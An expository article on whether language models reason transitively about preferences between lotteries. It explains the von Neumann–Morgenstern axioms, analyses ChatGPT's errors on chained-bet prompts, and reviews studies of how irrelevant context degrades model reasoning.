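# Transitivity in language models' preference reasoning: tests with chained choices between lotteries

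## Lotteries, preferences and the transitivity axiom

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity is one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Psychologists have tested whether people's preferences are transitive for more than half a century. Since 2023, researchers have also been testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

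Testing language models for transitivity is partly of practical interest, because developers increasingly use them as agents that make decisions. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) argue in *STEER*, a benchmark of economic rationality, that trusting such an agent requires a way to assess how it decides. Transitivity suits this purpose because, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, it can be used to measure consistency even when a question has no clear right answer.

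### Lotteries

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. Bet, gamble and prospect are other words for the same thing. The outcomes can be anything a person might care about, not only sums of money. In an early test of ChatGPT, Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making*, used bets over household goods, among them these three:

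- Bet A: a 50% chance of a car and a 50% chance of a computer.
- Bet B: a 50% chance of a TV and a 50% chance of a computer.
- Bet C: a 50% chance of an egg and a 50% chance of a computer.

If the possible outcomes are x₁, …, xₙ, a lottery is a list L = (p₁, …, pₙ) of non-negative probabilities that sum to 1. With the outcomes in the order car, computer, TV, egg, bet A is (½, ½, 0, 0), bet B is (0, ½, ½, 0) and bet C is (0, ½, 0, ½). A TV for certain is also a lottery, (0, 0, 1, 0), which Bonanno (2015), in an open-access game theory textbook, calls a degenerate lottery. Treating certain goods as lotteries means they can be ranked together with risky bets.

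The prize in a lottery may itself be a lottery. Suppose a coin toss gives a car on heads and a ticket for bet C on tails. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives a ½ chance of the car, a ¼ chance of the computer and a ¼ chance of the egg. Expected utility theory treats this two-stage bet as the same lottery as a one-stage bet with those probabilities. A mixture that gives lottery L with probability α and lottery N otherwise is written αL + (1 − α)N.

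### Preference, indifference and cycles

The basic relation is weak preference. L ≿ M means that the agent considers L at least as good as M, and the other two relations follow from it:

- Strict preference, L ≻ M: the agent considers L at least as good as M, but does not consider M at least as good as L.
- Indifference, L ~ M: the agent considers each at least as good as the other.

Indifference is a judgement that two lotteries are equally good. It differs from having no view, in which case neither L ≿ M nor M ≿ L holds, and from an observer's not knowing what the agent prefers. In everyday English "no preference" can mean any of the three, so an answer in those words needs careful reading.

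The theory restricts how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what the agent may like. It accommodates a person who would rather have an egg than a car as readily as one who would rather have the car.

A cycle is a closed loop of strict preferences, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Someone with this cycle over the three household bets has no best bet among them: whichever one the person picks, there is another that he or she likes better. (The "money pump" argument turns on trades that exploit such a loop.)

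### The four axioms

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which conditions on preferences between lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. These conditions can be written in several equivalent ways. In *Sparks of Rationality*, a study of reasoning models, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use the following four conditions, which apply to any lotteries L, M and N.

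1. Completeness: L ≿ M, or M ≿ L, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability α strictly between 0 and 1 for which M ~ αL + (1 − α)N. Some mixture of the better lottery and the worse one is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
4. Independence: for any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≿ αM + (1 − α)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

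The second axiom concerns weak preference, whereas most tests of language models involve strict preference. The axiom implies that strict preference is transitive too. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≿ B and B ≿ C, so A ≿ C by the axiom. If C ≿ A also held, it would combine with A ≿ B to give C ≿ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A ≻ C. Similar reasoning shows that A ≻ B and B ~ C give A ≻ C, and that A ~ B and B ~ C give A ~ C.

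The axiom applies only when preferences form a chain. If a person prefers the car to the egg and the TV to the egg, the axiom doesn't determine which they prefer between the car and the TV.

Continuity is easiest to see with single goods. Consider a person who prefers a car to a TV and the TV to an egg, and who can choose between the TV and a lottery that yields either the car or the egg. The person prefers the lottery when the car is nearly certain and the TV when the egg is nearly certain. The continuity axiom guarantees that at some probability in between, the person is indifferent between the two.

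Household bets A and B both contain a 50% chance of a computer, so under independence the preference between them must match the preference between a car and a TV, whatever the person thinks of computers.

Accounts of the independence axiom differ in whether they state one direction or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) gives only one, which says that if M is at least as good as L, it stays so after both are mixed in the same way with a third lottery. The converse is also needed. For example, a person might consider all lotteries with some chance of a car equally good, and better than getting an egg for sure. These preferences meet the one-way condition and the other three axioms, but they don't fit any expected utility calculation. If the car had a higher utility than the egg, a sure car would be better than a 50% chance of a car and a 50% chance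 of an egg. The two-way version excludes these preferences because the person prefers a car to an egg but becomes indifferent when each is mixed half and half with a car.

Bonanno derives the same theorem from another list of axioms. It combines completeness and transitivity into one axiom, adds a separate one under which a higher chance of the best outcome is better, and states independence as a rule for substituting equally good prizes. Raman and colleagues use "independence" more loosely, for the condition that introducing a third lottery should not change the preference between two others.

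### From the axioms to expected utility

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). It is called a representation theorem because the expected utilities represent a ranking that the agent already has. The agent need not calculate them or know what utility is.

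Bonanno describes how to find the numbers by asking questions. Take a person who ranks the car first, then the computer, the TV and the egg. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0, so u(car) = 1 and u(egg) = 0. For each remaining good, the person names the chance of a car, with an egg otherwise, that would be just as good as having that good for certain. Continuity ensures that such a chance exists. If the answers are 60% for the computer and 40% for the TV, then u(computer) = 0.6 and u(TV) = 0.4. The three bets now have these expected utilities:

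- EU(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8
- EU(B) = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5
- EU(C) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3

So A ≻ B ≻ C, and A ≻ C. The computer adds 0.3 to every line, which does not change the order, as independence requires.

The calculation also shows how the proof of the theorem works. In bet B, we can replace the TV with the lottery that the person finds equally good, a 40% chance of a car and a 60% chance of an egg, and then replace the computer in the same way. This leaves a 50% chance of a car and a 50% chance of an egg, and the chance of a car, 0.5, is the expected utility of bet B. Independence implies that the person finds each new lottery as good as the one before it, and transitivity then implies that they find the last lottery as good as the first. Once every bet has been reduced to some chance of a car and otherwise an egg, the bets can be ranked by their chances of a car.

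The utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 changes the three results to 13, 10 and 8, but their ranking stays the same. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant preserves the representation, and no other kind of change does.

Any such representation requires transitive preferences. It ranks the three bets by the numbers U(A), U(B) and U(C).

If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then U(A) > U(B) and U(B) > U(C).

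Therefore U(A) > U(C), and so A ≻ C.

A preference cycle would require U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. This holds for any ranking by numbers, whether or not they are expected utilities. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, numbers can represent their order. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, don't show how much better one option is than another. The continuity and independence axioms make it meaningful to average utilities across a lottery's outcomes. Song and colleagues use the broader notion of utility and call a decision process rational if some utility function describes its responses well.

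### Inference tests and choice tests

Researchers have applied the axiom to language models in two ways.

In an inference test, the model is told someone's preferences over some pairs and has to work out what follows for another pair. Tang and Kejriwal use the three household bets in one of their questions to ChatGPT. The user says they prefer bet A to bet B and bet B to bet C, and then asks, "What is my preference involving bet A and bet C?" If the user's preferences are transitive, the correct answer is that they prefer bet A. The model doesn't need a view about cars or eggs to reach this answer, which would be the same even if the stated preferences ran against common sense.

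A question of this type is determined if its answer follows from the stated preferences, and undetermined otherwise. For example, if the user prefers both A and C to B, a question about which of A and C they prefer is undetermined. The right reply to an undetermined question is that the information is insufficient.

In a choice test, the model chooses within each pair itself instead of being given someone else's preferences, and the researchers check whether its choices are consistent. A question from Song and colleagues begins "Gamble 1 can give 25.43 with a chance of 7/24", offers a second gamble that gives 24.16 with a chance of 1/3, and ends "Which do you choose?" The average payouts are about 7.42 and 8.05, so an agent that cares only about average winnings takes the second. But expected utility theory does not prescribe an attitude to risk, and an agent whose utility function gives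 enough weight to the larger prize takes the first. Either answer is acceptable on its own, so a violation can appear only across several questions, for instance when a model chooses the first gamble over the second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

The basic unit of a choice test is therefore a set of three options and the three pairs they form. Tak and colleagues query a model on every pair in such a set and allow the answers "A", "B" or "Indifferent". A model's chance of passing by luck depends on which answers are allowed. If it must pick one option from each pair, six of the eight answer patterns are orderings and two are cycles, so choices made by coin toss would be transitive three times out of four. With "Indifferent" allowed, there are 27 patterns and only 13 are transitive, because a set such as A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C now counts as a violation. These counts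 assume one answer per pair. Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, and researchers use probabilistic versions of transitivity for repeated choices.

Some tests are harder to classify. Raman and colleagues define "transitivity over lotteries" as an ability to select among lotteries consistently, which describes a model's own choices. But their benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct option. A model's own preferences cannot determine which option is correct, so each question must include stated preferences or some other assumption that does.

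An inference test measures deduction about another person's preferences, while a choice test measures the consistency of the model's own choices. Success on one does not imply success on the other. A model that always picks the gamble with the larger prize will choose transitively, because prizes are ordered by size, but it may still be unable to draw a conclusion from two preferences that a user states. A model may also deduce correctly what a user must prefer and then choose in a cycle when offered the gambles one pair at a time.

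## The first test: two chained choices put to ChatGPT

Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *Evaluating deep generative models on cognitive tasks*, asked ChatGPT two questions about chained preferences between bets. The paper is the journal version of a pilot evaluation they posted in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wrote the questions themselves in simple, uniform language, did not try to trick the model, and printed its answers unedited.

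### The prompts and the answers

Each prompt describes three bets, which in the second prompt are the household bets from the previous section. Every bet gives a 50% chance of a computer, so the bets differ only in the prize that makes up the other 50%:

| | Other prize in bet A | Other prize in bet B | Other prize in bet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch prompt | watch | egg | TV |
| Car prompt | car | TV | egg |

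In both prompts the user says they prefer bet A to bet B and bet B to bet C, then asks which of A and C they prefer. Tang and Kejriwal wanted one set of preferences that agreed with common sense and one that could go against it. The watch prompt, for example, describes someone who would rather have an egg than a TV. A model that relied on what people usually like instead of what the user had said might get the car prompt right and the watch prompt wrong.

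ChatGPT got both wrong. For the watch prompt, it answered that the user preferred a computer to any other prize, and so had no preference between A and C because both offered a 50% chance of a computer. For the car prompt, it correctly noted that the user preferred the car to the TV and the egg, but again concluded that the user had no preference between A and C because of the computer. Odd preferences can't fully explain these errors, since the car prompt contains none.

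### Two ways to reach the right answer

The short solution is to apply transitivity directly to the bets. The user has said that A ≻ B and B ≻ C, so A ≻ C.

The longer way uses the independence axiom to remove the computer. For the watch prompt it has four steps:

1. Bet A mixes a watch half and half with a computer, and bet B mixes an egg half and half with a computer. The user prefers A to B, so by independence they prefer a watch to an egg.
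2. Bets B and C differ only in the egg and the TV. The user prefers B to C, so they prefer an egg to a TV.
3. Watch ≻ egg and egg ≻ TV, so by transitivity watch ≻ TV.
4. Mixing the watch and the TV half and half with a computer turns them back into bets A and C. By independence, A ≻ C.

The argument needs transitivity as well as independence. Independence moves the comparison from bets to goods, but only transitivity connects the watch to the TV. The first two steps also need the two-way version of independence, because they go from a preference between mixtures to a preference between the things mixed. Applying the same steps to the car prompt gives car ≻ TV ≻ egg, and again A ≻ C.

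When ChatGPT answered the car prompt, it had already ranked the car above the egg, which is the result of the third step in this second argument. Independence alone then implies A ≻ C, so ChatGPT's answer to the prompt conflicts with independence as well as transitivity.

Numbers give the same result. Suppose the watch has a utility of 3, the egg 2, the TV 1 and the computer 10:

- EU(A) = ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 6.5
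- EU(B) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6
- EU(C) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5

These utilities make the computer by far the best prize, as ChatGPT supposed, but it still cancels out of every comparison:

EU(A) − EU(C) = ½ × (u(watch) − u(TV)) = 1

Any other utilities that rank the watch above the egg and the egg above the TV would put the bets in the same order. The gap between A and C is always the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, here 0.5 + 0.5. So A and C are the two bets furthest apart for this user, and they are the pair ChatGPT treated as equal.

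### Intransitive, but not a cycle

Together with what the user had said, ChatGPT's answer amounts to A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C. These preferences violate transitivity, which requires A ≻ C.

However, these preferences do not form a cycle, because they include no strict preference for C over A. Someone who held them would prefer to move from C to B and from B to A, but not from A back to C.

The difference matters for how researchers count violations. Of the 27 possible answer patterns when indifference is allowed, 14 are intransitive:

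- 2 are cycles.
- 6 have the form of ChatGPT's answer, with a chain of two strict preferences and indifference between its ends.
- 6 contain two indifferences and one strict preference.

A test that counts only cycles would therefore miss 12 of the 14 intransitive patterns, including this one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, counts only cycles as violations. It reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judge the answers. A judge that preferred A to B and B to C but called A and C equal would not add to those rates. Forcing the judge to pick A or C would only partly solve this, because a judge that settled ties by a coin toss would complete a cycle half the time and look transitive the other half.

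The phrase "no preference" is ambiguous, but indifference is the natural reading, because the reason ChatGPT gave was that both bets offered the same chance of a computer. The answer is also wrong on the other readings. If ChatGPT meant that the user had no view about A and C, that would also violate the axiom, which requires A to be at least as good as C. If it meant that it could not tell, it was mistaken, because the question has a definite answer. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can avoid the ambiguity. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards the first, should give each label a probability of one half.

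### ChatGPT's other answers

Tang and Kejriwal asked 14 more questions about decisions, most of them about the same household goods. Their comments on the answers come to seven right, five wrong and two mixed or unclear:

| Test | Questions | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence axiom | 2 | both right |
| Whether to take a single coin bet | 3 | all wrong |
| Choice between two coin bets | 2 | wrong with goods, right with money |
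| The same choice with a stated preference between the goods | 2 | both right |
| A bet on a die | 1 | partly right |
| Sure-thing principle | 2 | wrong with goods, unclear with money |
| Complex money bets | 2 | both right |

The independence questions are the most useful comparison because they used bets A and B from the watch prompt, including the computer. The user preferred a watch to an egg in one question and the reverse in the other. Each time the user asked which bet to take, and ChatGPT recommended the one with the preferred good. It was not misled by the computer, which it described as a possible bonus. But these questions were easier, because ChatGPT only had to find the bet that contained the good the user preferred. To compare A with C in the transitivity prompts, it had to go through bet B.

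Likewise, a model that gives the right advice on independence may not obey the axiom itself. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* put the Allais paradox to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. The paradox consists of two choices, each between a safer and a riskier gamble. Independence requires picking the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times, but many people pick the safer gamble in one choice and the riskier in the other. The model also violated independence, but in the opposite direction.

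In the single coin bet, the user would win a watch on heads and lose an egg on tails. ChatGPT had just agreed that a watch usually costs more than an egg, yet it put the expected gain at zero and advised against betting. The questions were somewhat confusing, since they asked whether to "bet on heads" or "bet on tails" in a game where the user wins on heads regardless. In the next test, which didn't have this problem, ChatGPT had to choose between that bet and its reverse, winning an egg on heads and losing a watch on tails. It judged the two equal. When $100 and $1 replaced the watch and the egg, it calculated expected gains of $49.50 and −$49.50 and chose correctly.

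ChatGPT also chose correctly between the two coin bets when the prizes were goods, once the user said which good they preferred, even if it was the egg. So it had lacked an explicit ranking of the prizes in that case. A missing ranking can't explain its failure on transitivity, because those prompts included the user's preferences.

Some of the grading was rough, as in the die question. The user would get a watch on a roll of one and give up an egg on any other roll. ChatGPT worked out the probabilities correctly, 1/6 and 5/6, but claimed that giving away an egg had the higher expected value. It then advised the user to roll, which Tang and Kejriwal accepted as the correct part of the answer. Yet rolling has a positive expected value only if a watch is worth more than five eggs. Most people would agree that it is, but the prompt doesn't give the value of either, so this is an assumption.

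The sure-thing principle comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. If a person would prefer one lottery to another on learning that some event had happened, and also on learning that it had not, they should prefer it without knowing either way. The user in this test preferred the first of these bets to the second:

- a 60% chance of a car, a 10% chance of a coffee and a 30% chance of an egg
- a 60% chance of a computer, a 10% chance of nothing and a 30% chance of an egg

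The prompt then replaced the egg with a diamond in both bets and asked for the user's preference again. That preference should not change, because both bets include the egg in the first version and the diamond in the second. ChatGPT answered that it depended on how much the user valued diamonds.

With the probabilities given, this is another application of independence, since each bet is a 70% chance of one lottery and a 30% chance of something that both bets share. Yet ChatGPT passed the test labelled "independence" and failed this one. One difference between the tests is what the user stated. In four questions, the user stated a preference between goods and asked about bets, and ChatGPT got all four right. In another four, on transitivity and the sure-thing principle, the user stated preferences between bets and asked about other bets. ChatGPT got three of those wrong, and its fourth answer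 was unclear. This suggests that ChatGPT had trouble reasoning from a preference between whole bets. But the pattern was found after the fact in eight answers, and the two groups of questions also differ in other ways.

ChatGPT correctly calculated the expected values in the two most complicated betting questions. One question had two bets with three outcomes each, with expected values of $330 and $830. In the other, one bet had a second bet as a prize, and the expected values were $500 and $350. Tang and Kejriwal suggest that problems about money are common in ChatGPT's training data and problems about household goods are less common. Both transitivity prompts used household goods instead of money, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT would have followed a chain of bets on sums of money.

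### How much two answers can show

The failures on transitivity rest on two prompts with one published answer each. For two failures in two trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 16% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate at which two failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

p² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.158

The results are therefore evidence against ChatGPT making this mistake only very rarely, but they don't show whether it made the mistake sometimes or always. A model that failed on 60% of such questions would fail twice in a row 36% of the time.

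Even this interval depends on treating the prompts as independent draws from a large stock of similar questions, but the same two people wrote both, using nearly identical wording and the same prize. Tang and Kejriwal also ran each experiment in a single short session, usually with several prompts in sequence. If the car prompt followed the watch prompt in the same conversation, ChatGPT's first answer was part of the text it was responding to, and it may have repeated its mistake, which would make the two answers closer to one observation than two.

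Asking the same question many times would have helped. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) treats a model's choice between two alternatives as a distribution rather than a single answer. The 2023 study did include one informal check, in which Tang and Kejriwal corrected grammatical errors such as "a egg" in some prompts and ran those prompts again. The new answers were largely consistent with the originals, but Tang and Kejriwal don't say how many times they ran each prompt or how often an answer changed.

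The wording may also have affected ChatGPT's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that an irrational answer may reflect how a question is phrased or how the model is evaluated, rather than a basic lack of competence. "What is my preference involving bet A and bet C?" is vaguer than "which bet should I take?", which the independence prompts used. The study didn't test the transitivity prompts with the clearer question or without the computer, so its results can't distinguish difficulty with the inference from confusion about the wording or the shared prize.

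Tang and Kejriwal didn't give ChatGPT's answers a numerical score either. They did score the other model in the study, the image generator DALL-E 2, whose pictures were correct 40% of the time in the journal version. They argue that answers from generative models are hard to grade because nobody can list the possible answers in advance. That is a fair point about open-ended advice, but it hardly applies to the transitivity prompts, which have one correct conclusion, so a hundred variations with different goods would have been easy to mark.

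According to the abstract, many of ChatGPT's decisions "violate at least one of the axioms". This is a strong claim, given that the study tested two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by name, with two questions each, and ChatGPT passed on independence. The transitivity prompts do show that ChatGPT, in early 2023, could fail to combine two preferences that the user had stated in the same message.

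### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the two prompts on a newer model. Researchers have instead built larger tests, including the benchmark by Raman and colleagues, a study of ten Llama models by Song and colleagues, and the four-axiom test by Tak and colleagues. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that models widely violated the axioms in Tak's test, but that those that generate additional reasoning before answering complied much better.

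Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on coin bets in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and estimated the fixed amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. It rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they equate with perfect risk neutrality. They found that many recent models treat such choices as purely numerical and largely ignore what the prize is, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context. By contrast, the ChatGPT of 2023 did well with dollars and badly with watches and eggs. The comparison is loose, however, because the newer tests state the amount of each prize as a number, which the watch and egg bets did not.

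*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes the recent test closest in form to this one. The researchers told a model two relationships among three people or things and asked about another that followed from them. Some tasks involved orderings, such as who is older than whom, which have the same logical structure as a chain of preferences. They tested 11 models, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, without worked examples or special training. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most of the 14 settings, and still did so when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

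Qin and colleagues also altered the models' internal states to find out how they reached these answers. The models mostly stored the two stated relationships separately and combined them only when a question required it. If preferences work the same way, a model reading the watch prompt would store A ≻ B and B ≻ C separately and combine them when the user asks about A and C.

Given these results, it would be surprising if today's leading models failed on a simple chain of two preferences. But none of the tasks that Qin and colleagues describe involves preferences or bets, and their short statements contain nothing like the computer, an irrelevant prize that appears in all three bets. The results therefore don't show how often such a shared prize would still mislead a model.

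## Irrelevant and specious reasoning in the answers

ChatGPT gave reasons for both of its wrong answers, and the reasons go wrong in different ways. Tang and Kejriwal described the first answer as "specious" and the mention of the computer in the second as "irrelevant". They didn't define the words, but they point to two distinct faults:

- Irrelevant reasoning relies on a true statement that has no bearing on the conclusion.
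- Specious reasoning relies on a step that looks like support for the conclusion but is false or has no basis in the information given.

### Where each answer goes wrong

Each answer has three steps, and the last two are the same in both:

| Prompt | Step in ChatGPT's answer | True? | Helps to compare A with C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The user prefers a computer to every other prize | Unknown | No |
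| Watch | Bets A and C both offer a 50% chance of a computer | Yes | No |
| Watch | So the user has no preference between A and C | No | (conclusion) |
| Car | The user prefers the car to the TV and the egg | Yes | Yes |
| Car | Bets A and C both offer a 50% chance of a computer | Yes | No |
| Car | So the user has no preference between A and C | No | (conclusion) |

ChatGPT speciously claimed to infer from the prompt that the user preferred the computer. The user never compared the computer with anything. Their statements are consistent with liking it best, least or anywhere in between, because the computer adds the same amount to every bet.

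Even if the user did like computers best, it would not follow that they have no preference. To reach that conclusion, ChatGPT had to assume, without saying so, that two bets are equally good if they offer the same chance of a computer. But bets A and B also offer the same chance of a computer, and so do B and C. The user would then be indifferent between all three bets, which contradicts both preferences in the prompt.

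ChatGPT invented no preference in its answer to the car prompt. Tang and Kejriwal credit it with finding the order car, TV, egg, although it only ranked the car above the other two. That ranking was enough to choose bet A, but ChatGPT discarded it because both bets contained a computer.

In the transitivity answers, ChatGPT mistakenly treated the computer as a reason for indifference. The computer would have been relevant if one bet had offered a better chance of a computer than the other. Mentioning it was not itself an error, since ChatGPT also did so in the independence questions and still recommended the right bet.

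### Possible explanations

ChatGPT may have fixated on a repeated item, which would explain both answers. The computer appears three times in each transitivity prompt, while every other prize appears once. In the independence questions the computer appears twice, but so do the watch and the egg, because the user also names them when stating a preference. So the computer stood out only in the prompts that ChatGPT got wrong. This is only weak evidence, because the independence questions were also easier.

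Conflict with common sense can explain at most the answer to the watch prompt, since the car prompt describes ordinary tastes. The user's preference for an egg over a TV may have led ChatGPT to look for some other preference in the watch prompt. But ChatGPT had accepted a preference for an egg over a watch in one of the independence questions.

People make a nearly opposite mistake. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the isolation effect, in which people simplify a choice by ignoring what the options have in common. When they offered a 20% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds or a 25% chance of 3,000, 65% of participants chose the larger prize. They then described a two-stage game. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either an 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000, and had to choose before the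 game began. The overall chances were again 20% and 25%, but this time 78% chose the 3,000. Most people had apparently ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

ChatGPT kept the shared part and ignored the parts that differed. A person who dropped the computer from the car prompt would compare a car with an egg and answer correctly. The independence axiom allows people to drop the shared part in this way. The isolation effect conflicts with expected utility theory because people drop a shared part under one description of a gamble and not under another, so their choice depends on the description.

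### Distraction in controlled tests

Irrelevant details also mislead models in other kinds of problem. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 school arithmetic problems. They mainly tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, using a prompt with a worked example. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 72.4%, and it solved only six of the 100 problems correctly whichever sentence they added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%, against 80.7% for a different topic) and when it reused a name from the problem (68.3%, against 76.6% when it did not).

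In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which costs $48 a year. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. The model repeated this sentence and then multiplied $8 by 12 to get $96. It never used the number ten, so an irrelevant sentence can apparently disrupt a calculation even when the model doesn't use the sentence's numbers.

Models can also turn an irrelevant fact into a specious step. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, then asks how many kiwis he has. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Adding irrelevant facts like this one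 reduced the tested models' accuracy by up to about 65%.

Irrelevant text still lowers newer models' scores, though by widely varying amounts. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before answering, on 11 datasets. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading passage, written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a chat history and 48.0 with a misleading passage. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. On competition mathematics alone, its score fell only from 87.7 to 81.3 with a random document and 83.2 with a misleading passage.

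In the most relevant recent experiment, *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically of about 37 words. The passage did not change the correct answer, so each problem served as its own control. Adding the passage reduced the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the harm from the passage. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

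By contrast, irrelevant statements did little damage in a test of simple logic. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) gave 16 open-weight models a chain of four if-then rules mixed with up to 128 irrelevant ones. Most models remained reliable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no errors even with 128. The lowest scores with 128 were 80%, although one model scored 65% with 64.

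These rules may have been easy to ignore because they used different terms from the chain. Related material seems harder to ignore. *DAGGER* (2026) studied distractors in mathematics problems and found that the most harmful were quantities belonging to people or things related to the question's subject. Models specialised for reasoning did better than others on these problems but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points.

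The computer in ChatGPT's prompts was closely related to the question, since it was a prize in every bet. These experiments suggest that this type of detail should distract a model most. But none of them used a prize shared between lotteries, and most added sentences to a problem instead of repeating something already in it. They make fixation on the computer a plausible explanation but don't test it. A direct test would compare the original prompts with versions that mention the shared prize only once.

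### Grading answers and reasoning separately

A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, and good reasoning can precede a wrong answer. The car prompt could produce all four combinations:

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The user prefers A to B and B to C, so they prefer A to C. | Most people like cars more than eggs, so the user prefers A. |
| Wrong answer | The user prefers the car to the egg, so they prefer A. Final answer: no preference. | Both bets offer a computer, so the user has no preference. |

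A test that marks only the answer would give full credit for the argument about what most people like, even though the same argument would fail for a user who preferred eggs to cars. The test would also mark a slip in the final line the same as a failure to follow the chain. Both of ChatGPT's answers belong in the bottom right cell, although the second includes a correct step.

*TrAC* (2026) gives a simple example of sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. A model's working reaches x − 2 = 8, which means x is 10, but the model returns 8. The paper proposes prompting the model for its answer again after the completed reasoning and checking whether the two answers agree.

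Whether reasoning is sound is a separate question from whether it supports the answer. Incorrect reasoning can fully support an incorrect answer, as in the kiwi problem, where 185 follows from the mistaken subtraction. *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning in several languages, classifies responses by whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning supports it.

Akimitsu had another model, Grok 4.3, grade the answer, the reasoning, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share in which the answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. So the passage mostly caused models to reason incorrectly, and they then gave answers consistent with that reasoning. In ChatGPT's answer to the car prompt, by contrast,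 the distraction came after a correct step and overrode it.

Marking only final answers can also understate the effect of a distraction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, 2025) gave six models arithmetic problems containing one to 15 irrelevant statements and used a program to check every step. On problems that needed five steps, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with no faulty step fell from 26% to 2% as the number of irrelevant statements rose. Final-answer scores remained relatively high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the worked examples in the prompt, which taught models the expected format. Luck may also have helped, since the problems use arithmetic modulo 5 and so have only five possible answers.

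### The Qwen3 trace

A mismatch between reasoning and answer also appears in the axiom study by Tak and colleagues, which prints some of the text that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, generated before answering. One question offered $20 as option A and $30 as option B, and allowed only "A", "B" or "Indifferent" as a reply. The reasoning alternates between the point that $30 is more money and the point that an AI has no preferences and cannot receive money. It ends with "So I should respond with Indifferent", but the model answered B.

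B is the obvious choice for anyone who wants more money, so the answer alone doesn't show a problem. But the reasoning is specious because it equates having no preference with indifference.

A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer can change its transitivity score. Suppose bad reasoning led a model to "Indifferent" for every pair in a set of three sums of money. If it answered "Indifferent" each time, its answers would be transitive despite the bad reasoning. If it instead chose the larger sum for one pair, that mismatch would make the set intransitive.

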